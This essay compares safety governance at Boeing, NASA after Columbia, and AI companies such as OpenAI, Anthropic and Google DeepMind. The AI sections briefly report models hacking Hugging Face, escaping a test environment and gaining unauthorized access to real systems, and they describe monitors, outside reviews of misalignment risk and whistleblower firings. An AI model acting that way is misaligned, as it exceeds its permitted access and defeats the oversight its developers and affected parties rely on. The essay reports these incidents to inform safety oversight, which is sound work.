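The FAA also has competing interests. When Bedford supported the move to 47, he told Reuters, "It's important for the country that Boeing is successful", and predicted further increases within 90 days (Shepardson (2026)). Forecasting the next increase before the company has stabilized the current one makes it harder for FAA inspectors to say no, though he may have been expressing confidence in their work.

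That forecast was too optimistic. By October, Boeing was aiming for 52 a month in 2027 (CAPA, *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*). The FAA has added Boeing's new 737 line in Everett to the company's production certificate. But on November 23, 2026, Boeing was still in the final stages of an FAA audit that it must complete before it can deliver airplanes from Everett or raise production (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

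## Arguments for separating safety from programs, and NASA's experience

Neither the prosecutors, the courts nor the FAA settled whether a company should separate safety from its programs. The argument for doing so has four steps:

1. Organizations reward program managers for staying on budget and on schedule.
2. Those rewards bias the managers' judgments about safety.
3. Safety staff who report to someone outside the program do not have that bias.
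4. Those staff still know enough, and have enough power, to change what the program does.

Each step faces a serious objection. NASA's experience is relevant to all of them because the agency tried to make safety independent of its space shuttle program after losing Challenger in 1986, and again after losing Columbia in 2003.

### Rewards and judgment

A good objection to separating safety from programs is that program managers, though they have budgets and deadlines to meet, also have strong reasons to avoid an accident. The MAX crashes cost Boeing billions of dollars and led to the firing of its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, so even a purely selfish manager should want a safe airplane.

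A missed deadline embarrasses a program manager within weeks, but a weak design may not fail for years, and by then someone else may be running the program. A company could give safety more weight in bonuses instead of changing reporting lines. But accidents that did not happen are hard to measure, so managers would still have a somewhat stronger incentive to meet deadlines than to prevent design failures.

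It is harder to show that rewards cause bad safety decisions. The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and made a hole in the wing. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), program leaders decided that the foam strike was only a maintenance problem long before anyone analyzed it. Engineers asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that could have shown it. At the time, the program was under pressure to launch a section of the space station on schedule.

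Past success might explain the managers' confidence just as well as schedule pressure does. Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years without destroying one, and a safety engineer with no deadline could have been equally confident after seeing that record. Changing whom safety engineers report to would not correct a mistaken belief that they and the managers share.

Both explanations can be true. An independent engineer might share the program's confidence, but she could ask for photographs without putting her own schedule at risk. Separating safety from programs should therefore prevent some errors of judgment, though probably not those that come from assumptions shared across the organization.

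### Independence and knowledge

Safety staff outside a program still work for an organization that wants the program to succeed, and they may depend on the program for money even if they don't report to it. After the Challenger accident, a presidential commission told NASA to create a safety office independent of its programs. NASA set one up at headquarters, but safety staff at its field centers continued to get most of their funding from the activities they were supposed to check.

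NASA programs in effect bought safety services, so they helped pay the people overseeing them. One manager at the Johnson Space Center represented the center, the shuttle program and headquarters at different points in the safety process. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board pointed out that NASA expected him to independently assess his own activities.

Defenders of separation usually reply that NASA had not separated safety thoroughly enough, and that funding should have moved along with the reporting lines. That is fair, but it implies that changing the reporting lines alone achieves little. Even full separation can only weaken the bias, because the employer will always have an interest in the result.

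The most damaging objection is that independent staff may have too little influence to make a difference. Although the board favored independence, it found that NASA's system safety engineers were already separate from mainstream engineering and were "not vigorous enough to have an impact on system design". In meetings they faced people who almost always had more information and could do more analysis. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld observed in *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident* that NASA's safety program had kept its name while many of its important functions had moved to contractors or disappeared.

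The board proposed giving independence to strong engineers in charge of the technical rules. Its main example was the US Navy's reactor program, where the engineers who set the requirements are responsible for safety, rather than a separate office that reviews their work. The Navy had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident.

The board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, a research center with about 2,200 technical staff that independently checks rockets for the US Air Force. Launches it was involved in failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches. The launch comparison does not adjust for differences between the rockets, and the Navy's program also had unusual training and protection from budget pressure. The two programs show that independent engineers can be powerful, but not how much of the safety record is due to their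 independence.

### What separation can cost

Separation can make engineers less willing to share information. The FAA's expert panel heard that some Boeing employees, including unit members who were not performing a delegated function at the time, hesitated to talk to unit members about compliance.

The panel also wrote that people in some organizations could not openly exchange information with engineering unit members during the design phase, and that this might be hampering the engineering.

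The silence more likely came from the rules on interference than from the new reporting lines, since an engineer can talk to a unit member as easily under one supervisor as under another. Boeing had trained its staff about interference, and Congress had made managers personally liable for it, so a cautious person could reasonably conclude that saying nothing was safest. The panel suggested two steps that would reduce the silence while keeping the protection against interference. Boeing should remind employees that unit members may help show compliance, and when it investigates a complaint and does not substantiate it, it should still look for ways both sides could work together better.

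Another worry is that program staff will feel less responsible for safety once it is somebody else's job. The FAA raises a related concern when it describes a safety management system as a tool for decision-makers, in contrast to a traditional safety program that is separate from business decisions. But before the Columbia accident, NASA's policy made program managers responsible for safety, and they still accepted the foam strikes. An organization can also divide the work so that the program must meet the safety requirements but cannot relax them.

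Disputes may also move too slowly up separate chains of command. Columbia's last flight lasted 16 days, so someone would have had to settle a disagreement about the photographs almost at once for the decision to be useful. Boeing's interference complaints took most of a year to close. The best solution is to let someone close to the work refuse approval, as Boeing's unit members can. The program then has to appeal, rather than the safety engineer, so delay no longer favors the program.

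Finally, separating safety from programs moves the conflict between safety and schedule up to the chief executive, who is responsible for both, rather than removing it. Separation may still help, because the chief executive then hears the objection directly from the person who holds it, and everyone knows who made the decision. NASA faced this situation in 2006.

### Why the Columbia board wanted an independent authority

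At the time of the accident, the shuttle program controlled its own schedule, costs, safety and technical requirements. It could also grant waivers to fly without meeting a requirement. NASA listed 4,222 items whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. More than 36 percent of those waivers had gone ten years without a review. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said in 2003, as Warwick reported.

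The board recommended an independent technical engineering authority that would:

- set the shuttle's technical standards and be the only body able to waive them
- decide which events counted as anomalies
- run the systems for analyzing and reporting hazards
- independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch

Headquarters would fund this authority, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct command of the shuttle program's safety staff. Engineers would decide what was technically acceptable, and safety staff would check that the program complied.

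### How NASA built the authority and changed it

NASA first set up the Engineering and Safety Center, a group of experts who could examine a technical problem anywhere in the agency. Government Executive's *Safety assessments released on four NASA projects* (2004) reported that the center had a budget of $45 million and handled 49 requests in six months, at least two of them anonymous. Its leaders said they could stop a flight, but this was not the authority the board had asked for. NASA was still working out the details of that authority.

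Under the arrangement NASA eventually adopted, the chief engineer held technical authority and delegated it to experts called technical warrant holders. Some were responsible for a system, such as the orbiter, and others for an engineering discipline. They approved requirements and waivers. They did not report to program managers, and a headquarters fund paid for their work as warrant holders. On matters of human safety, a warrant holder had the same authority as a program manager, and either could take a disagreement to headquarters.

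Michael Griffin became NASA's administrator in April 2005. After that summer's shuttle flight, the first since the Columbia accident, he and the chief engineer began to replace the warrant holders. They moved the warrant holders' authority into the existing engineering departments at NASA's field centers, under the center directors. NASA wanted to make the engineers who did the technical work clearly responsible for it and to rebuild expertise across the agency. It also planned senior technical posts that paid as much as executive management posts, so that good engineers could advance without becoming managers.

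The shuttle program still did not control the rules. Before a flight, the engineering authority certified that the requirements were adequate for safe operation, the program manager certified that the program had met them, and safety staff certified that the manager had complied. The separate chains of command met only in the administrator's office.

The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2005) warned that an authority whose independence relied on center directors might not be what the board had envisioned. The directors would have to keep strictly to their institutional duties and avoid the informal chains of command that had contributed to the loss of Columbia. NASA had also declined to give the shuttle's safety staff direct funding or a direct reporting line, despite the board's recommendation. The inspector general asked NASA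 to demonstrate that its oversight was nonetheless independent, and NASA agreed.

NASA thus gave up some independence in the hope of gaining knowledge and clearer responsibility. The result was fairly similar to Boeing's 2019 arrangement, in which engineers reported to a technical chief but still worked closely with the programs.

### The 2005 risk analysis

Before NASA replaced the warrant holders, it asked Nancy Leveson's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to help assess the new authority. Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005) treated safety as a problem of control in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*. In their view, accidents happen when an organization fails to keep its equipment, people and decisions within safe limits, even if no part has broken.

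The group began with the hazard that the authority was meant to prevent, which was poor engineering and management decisions that lead to an accident. It then listed the requirements the authority had to meet, such as having qualified experts make safety decisions and giving employees a way to express technical objections. The group traced each requirement to the people responsible for it and looked for gaps and overlaps.

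Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* describes several problems with NASA's new technical authority. Employees had no defined way to complain about a warrant holder, since all complaints went through the warrant holders. Nobody had the job of making sure that managers learned to use hazard analyses. It was also unclear how safety engineering tasks were divided between the new authority and the old safety offices, so each might assume that the other was doing them.

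The group next considered four general ways the authority could fail:

- It approves an unsafe decision.
- It blocks safe decisions and loses support by being too cautious.
- It takes too long.
- It makes good decisions that have too little effect on design or operations.

Applying these to each person's responsibilities produced about 250 specific risks. NASA's analysts, working separately, had found about 100, all of which were also on the MIT list. This is some evidence for the method, although Leveson acknowledged that NASA might have considered some of the other risks and discarded them.

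Dulac and colleagues built a computer simulation to see how the risks might develop over time. Its nine linked models covered subjects such as safety budgets, staff skills, launch rates and the aging of the shuttles. The group ran the simulation 200 times, varying its assumptions about the authority by up to 30 percent in either direction.

In more than 75 percent of the runs, the authority remained effective for a long time and kept risk low. Its effectiveness still declined somewhat, because success made people complacent and managers moved resources elsewhere. In the other runs, the authority did well at first and then collapsed. It had too few staff or too little support, so incidents occurred faster than it could investigate them. Investigators became less thorough, which led to weaker repairs and more incidents. The authority lost its credibility, and overwhelmed staff issued many waivers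 to keep the shuttles flying.

The group concluded that waivers increased sharply only after risk had risen, so counting them would alert NASA too late. The number of incidents awaiting investigation and the authority's ability to recruit the best engineers were better early indicators.

The 75 percent figure depends on the ranges the group chose and on a model built from documents, interviews and Leveson's long experience with the agency, so it is not the probability that NASA's authority would have succeeded. The analysis is more convincing about how an authority could fail than about how likely failure was.

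The paper's most useful criticism, which did not require a simulation, was that the warrant holders depended on "trusted agents" to collect and analyze information, and those agents also worked on the projects under review. Although the warrant holders had independent managers and budgets, a program could influence their decisions by keeping the agents busy or shaping what they reported. Boeing's unit members had a similar conflict when they helped write the showings of compliance that they later had to judge.

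Later events did not test the main prediction, because the simulation covered as many as 1,000 months and NASA began replacing the warrant holders after about a year. Leveson's group had listed weak support for the authority among the risks that NASA should assess immediately, and the warrant system did end because a new administrator, Griffin, preferred a different arrangement. This only partly supports the analysis, since there is no sign that the authority had collapsed in the way the simulation described before Griffin redesigned it.

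### The launch vote in 2006

A dispute arose under the revised arrangement in June 2006, when two of about 20 senior officials voted against launching the shuttle Discovery, according to Kestenbaum (2006). They were Chris Scolese, the chief engineer, and Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety.

Both were worried about 37 ice frost ramps, small pieces of foam on the fuel tank. NASA had formally classified the danger from the ramps as "probable/catastrophic". Griffin overruled the two men and approved the launch, as reported in Spaceflight Now's *Shuttle launch date set despite safety objections* (2006). The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch* said NASA had never before launched after such a finding by both its safety office and its chief engineer.

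Griffin had a reasonable case for launching. In *NASA Chief Michael Griffin's STS-121 Flight Rationale Explained*, he argued that foam damage would not stop the crew from reaching orbit, where they could consider repairs or wait on the space station for a rescue flight. Scolese and O'Connor agreed that the crew could return safely. In a joint statement from NASA (2006), they explained that they objected mainly to the risk of losing the shuttle and wanted to redesign the ramps first.

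However, it was unclear whether a redesign would be safer. Spaceflight Now reported that in a wind tunnel test, a large piece of the new ramp blew off, while the old one shed only a little foam. SpaceNews reported that engineers were divided about what to do. Griffin had already decided in April to keep the old ramps for this flight.

Discovery launched on July 4 and its crew came home safely. That does not prove Griffin right, because a risky decision can turn out well. The vote matters more for the argument, because the shuttle flew even though the head of the technical authority and the head of safety both voted no, and neither had a veto.

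Yet the process was much better than it had been for Columbia, when safety staff were largely silent. Two senior people outside the shuttle program objected at the launch review and then in public, and the administrator had to explain why he disagreed. Separating safety from the program let NASA debate the risk openly and keep a clear record of who had accepted it.

### NASA and Boeing compared

| | NASA | Boeing |
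|---|---|---|
| Final decision | The administrator | The chief executive on most matters; a unit member or the FAA on compliance |
| Funding | A headquarters fund for warrant holders' work; no direct funding for the shuttle's safety staff | Programs probably pay for engineering hours; the source of the safety office's budget is not public |
| Pay | Warrant holders did not report to program managers | Supervisors outside the programs rate most engineers but can ask programs for their opinion |
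| Information | Warrant holders relied on agents who also worked on projects | Unit members work closely with programs, but some colleagues hesitate to talk to them |

Boeing's arrangement for final decisions is stronger than NASA's was, at least where the law requires an approval. A unit member's refusal has legal force, and only the FAA can override it. NASA had no outside regulator that could ground the shuttle, so its administrator could treat even the chief engineer's vote as advice. For decisions that need no approval, such as how quickly to hire mechanics, Boeing's safety chief is in much the same position as O'Connor was.

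NASA's first arrangement handled funding better than Boeing's because a warrant holder could investigate a problem without asking the program to pay, while a Boeing engineer may still have to ask. Neither organization completely removed a program's influence over information, and probably no organization could, because the people who know most about a design are usually the ones working on it.

NASA's experience also shows that the conflict can arise without a profit motive, because the agency had a limited budget and a space station to finish.

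Two cases can show that a formally independent safety office can still depend on programs for its money, that an independent official can object clearly and still be overruled, and that a structure designed to protect independence can leave its most important information with people who have divided loyalties.

Boeing and NASA are too few cases to establish how much separating safety from programs reduces accidents. Both reorganized after a disaster, when people were paying more attention to safety and many other things were changing. A fair test would also include organizations that kept safety inside their programs, some of which never had a serious accident.

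NASA's later safety record is less informative than it looks. The agency lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights and none in the 22 flights between the Columbia accident and the fleet's retirement in 2011. If the risk per flight had stayed the same, NASA would still have had about a two-in-three chance of completing those 22 flights without a loss. Fatal airliner accidents are much rarer per flight, so even several more years without a crash would be weak evidence about the effect of Boeing's reporting lines on safety.

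Counting completed reforms is less useful than knowing how often independent staff objected, how the program responded, and what happened to those staff members' careers afterward. A task group found in 2005 that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the board's 15 recommendations for resuming flights. But seven of its members (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005) warned in the *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* that judging the recommendations one at a time could give a misleading impression of accomplishment.

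## What the Boeing case can tell AI companies

Leading AI companies employ people to judge whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and whether it could escape human control. Those people work for executives who want to finish the model and sell it. Boeing's safety engineers are in much the same position, so Boeing's experience since 2019 is relevant to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

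### Who has safety authority

Saachi Jain is OpenAI's head of safety. The company named her in August 2026 while denying a Financial Times report that it had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) quoted a spokesperson who said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The spokesperson did not say who Jain reports to.

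Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards, senior leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The original 2023 framework gave the board the right to reverse leadership's decisions. Boeing has published nothing as clear about its own board committee. Some of OpenAI's arrangements may have changed, because the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

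OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on how the company meets California and EU law, commits it not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. OpenAI also promises to record why it considers the risk acceptable and what could change that judgment. Material changes to the framework go to the board committee. The framework does not cover who sets safety staff's pay or how much computing power they receive.

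AI safety researchers need computing power to turn a suspicion into evidence, just as Boeing's engineers need engineering hours. In 2023 OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team that month. No comparable figure for 2026 appears to be public.

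OpenAI described its current checks in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026. The company reviews a model before moving it from research to use by its own staff, and again before release. It trains frontier models without live internet access, and a monitor automatically stops the job if a model gets online anyway. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for other concerns, which halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

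The 35 seconds start only after somebody decides to stop. When Edward Pierson raised a warning at the 737 factory in 2018, the executive who could halt the production line chose not to.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. No public case shows Boeing's safety office achieving anything similar. The pause shows that OpenAI can stop training after an incident. It doesn't show whether the company's safety staff could have stopped training based on a warning alone.

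Anthropic's central safety document is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the version in force in late 2024, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decisions and had to inform the board. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the officer's job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. Boeing had a similar overlap between safety and engineering while its safety chief reported to its chief engineer.

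Anthropic has since loosened the policy. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, complained that the third version abandoned the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. He also criticized a separate compliance framework for having no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both documents as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

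Flexibility in safety rules is reasonable when the science changes every few months, but it weakens a safety officer in a dispute with the chief executive, because she can no longer point to a written rule that settles the matter. Anthropic does review a new model before staff start using it, as its *Risk Report* (2026) describes. Its board also depends less on shareholders than Boeing's does, because a trust elects most of the directors, and the trustees may not directly hold company stock.

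In April 2025, Google DeepMind described two councils. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, analyzed risks from very capable AI and recommended safety measures. The second council reviewed research and projects.

In the table, "not public" means that no current public document is known to give the answer.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads the function | Saachi Jain | Jared Kaplan, as of October 2024 | Shane Legg's council, as of April 2025 |
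| That person's superior | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Can halt training or release | Company leadership; an automatic monitor in some cases | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2024 policy | Final decision-maker not public |
| Sets safety staff's pay | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Sets their computing budget | Not public | Not public | Not public |
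| Reaches the board | Material framework changes; a committee oversees leadership's decisions | Final decisions, under the 2024 policy | Not public |

### Three firings at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on its safety and alignment teams. Two of them had helped investigate how OpenAI's AI agents hacked the software company Hugging Face that summer. Korbak was the technical contact for two outside groups examining the hack, Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI.

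The three said OpenAI had punished them for speaking up about safety or working with outsiders, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organizations. Korbak wrote that the company cited his communication with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. The reason given in Wang's case was that she had opened an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for work and had been unable to get IT staff to remove that access.

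OpenAI denied retaliating. It told NPR that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) also covers the former employees' letter and the company's response.

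Outsiders cannot tell who is right in the OpenAI dispute or in the dispute over the two Boeing engineers' performance reviews. In both cases, the employer has the evidence. But Boeing had to report such complaints to the FAA, which could reject the company's conclusion. OpenAI has no equivalent regulator. Twenty House Democrats asked its chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*), but their letter could not compel him to act.

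Even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals, the way it handled them could frighten others. Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was that they "could be next, without being told why". OpenAI could reduce that fear by having an outside lawyer review the cases and publish a conclusion.

### Outsiders testing a company's safety claims

METR has gone further than most outsiders in checking a company's own safety argument. In October 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was a low catastrophic risk from misalignment, meaning models pursuing goals their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They had much less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment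 training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

That result is useful to the public because agreement based on the models' limited capabilities will not last as the models improve. An employee might hesitate to publish such a judgment about her own company.

For this review, METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact anything. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's review. METR had better terms for a second review in November, which covered the risks of AI automating AI research. Anthropic shared extensive internal data and could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether it had done so. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that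 the risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR had been harsher about Anthropic's February report on the same subject. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk.

Preparing for outside reviewers can itself expose mistakes. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to *An alignment assessment of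 recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026).

In November, OpenAI started a more ambitious program, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, with rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

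These assessors have one advantage over Boeing's unit members because OpenAI does not write their performance appraisals. However, they have much less power, since they can criticize a decision but cannot withhold approval.

### The missing regulator

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires companies to explain how they assess and control severe risks, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to do the same. Neither gives a company employee the job of approving a model on the government's behalf. Governments can restrict a model by other means, but nobody inside an AI company has the legal authority to withhold approval that a Boeing unit member has.

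AI companies have little to certify their models against. For the 787's lightning protection, the FAA had a written requirement and an agreed calculation method. OpenAI defines its own risk tiers, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* calls most of those for loss of control "exploratory". The company therefore writes the standard, shows that its model meets it, and makes the finding of compliance.

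California has a partial counterpart to the ban on interference. If an employee who assesses critical safety risks reports a serious danger or a violation, state law forbids a large AI developer to retaliate. It also requires the developer to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Unlike the law on Boeing's unit members, it protects people who disclose a problem rather than people who make a formal decision. A safety researcher who only recommends against a release and later gets a poor appraisal may struggle to show that the law covers her.

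Congress could give certain safety staff at AI companies protected authority before it has a full set of technical rules. For instance, a company might have to get a named employee to sign its risk assessment, and tell a regulator if executives went ahead without the signature. This would not guarantee a good decision, but it would record who accepted the risk. The regulator would still need enough experts of its own, which the FAA lacked during the MAX's certification.

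### Safety work inside model development

AI companies have a strong reason to keep safety researchers close to the people who build models. A model's behavior comes largely from its training, so anyone trying to make it more honest has to change that training. A separate team that received only the finished model could find problems but would have trouble fixing them, and by then a fix might mean repeating months of work.

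People who don't work on a model's training would also struggle to judge how safe that training is. In its August *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued in part that the specific methods it had used to train its models were somewhat unlikely to have produced hidden and pervasive misalignment. Someone who did not know those methods in detail could not make that argument or find a flaw in it. NASA's separate safety engineers had a similar problem before the Columbia accident.

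But only some safety work needs to stay inside model development. Researchers who make a model safer have to work on its training, while other people can choose the tests, judge the results and decide whether development continues. Those people will need the researchers' help to understand an odd result, but they do not need to report to the same boss or have a bonus that depends on the launch date.

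In a 2023 article, the AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposed a division of this kind for AI companies, based on the "three lines of defense" model that banks and other companies use to manage risk. Researchers and product teams would manage the risks of their own work. Risk and compliance specialists would advise and challenge them. Internal auditors, independent of management, would check both groups and report to the board. Schuett argued that this could close gaps in risk coverage and help directors oversee executives.

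Boeing has only partly built such a system. Its internal auditors now work for the safety chief, so they are poorly placed to audit the safety office itself. An AI company that put its auditors under the head of safety would have the same weakness.

Under this system, people may also become less candid with colleagues whose job is to check them, as some Boeing engineers did with unit members. AI companies could limit this by letting testers discuss early results freely while keeping the final decision formal.

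### Where aviation is a poor guide

OpenAI has itself made the comparison with aviation. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that companies should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The aspiration is for these documents to be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is hard, because new and complex behavior emerges at each level of capability.

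That description of the difficulty is fair, although it comes from a company that would have to meet the standard. Boeing's engineers can use decades of data on metal to calculate how a fitting will crack, but AI researchers have no comparable theory for predicting what a larger model will do. Clear reporting lines help an engineer's warning reach someone who can act on it, but engineers still need the knowledge to recognize the danger.

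AI models can also do harm before a company approves them for sale. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test environment, with no customer involved. A Boeing design normally endangers passengers only after certification, so a check at that point protects most of the people at risk. An AI company needs similar checks before training continues and before its own staff use the model. In this respect, OpenAI's November procedures are better than a copy of Boeing's would be.

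Another difference is that AI companies increasingly use their models to check their models. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that its first scan had flagged, and to review the misalignment section of its *Risk Report*. This is sensible, because no human team could read that many transcripts. But if the reviewing model shares a flaw with the model under review, having a different department run the review would not remove the flaw. Anthropic could check for shared flaws by having people, or another company's model, read a random sample of the same transcripts.

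### Questions a company should answer with numbers

Boeing never showed how each of its reforms affected the independence of its delegated staff. AI companies could avoid this gap by measuring such effects from the start. The questions below come from specific failures or gaps at Boeing.

| Question | What AI companies have published |
|---|---|
| How often did safety staff recommend a delay or a stop, and what did executives decide? | Individual pauses, but no counts |
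| What happened to the pay and careers of those who objected? | Nothing systematic; OpenAI disputes the claims of three former employees |
| What share of safety staff feel pressure or fear retaliation? | No known survey results |
| How much computing power did safety staff request and receive? | No current figures known |
| How many serious incidents did the company's own monitoring miss? | A partial answer from Anthropic, which disclosed one missed incident and the size of its searches |
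| Do outside reviewers agree with the company's risk assessment? | Yes, with serious reservations, in METR's two latest reviews of Anthropic |

Anthropic has the best public answers here, mostly because it let METR publish criticism. OpenAI's embedded assessments may narrow the gap. Google took part in METR's pilot study of risks from AI agents inside four companies, described in the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but one joint study is too little evidence to judge how Google's safety staff are faring.

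Boeing is ahead of all three on pressure and retaliation. Its surveys have flaws, but it has published figures for several years on the share of unit members who perceived interference. If an AI company's safety teams are so small that anyone could guess who had complained, it could combine several teams' results or report a two-year average, and hire an outside organization to collect the answers, as Boeing did.
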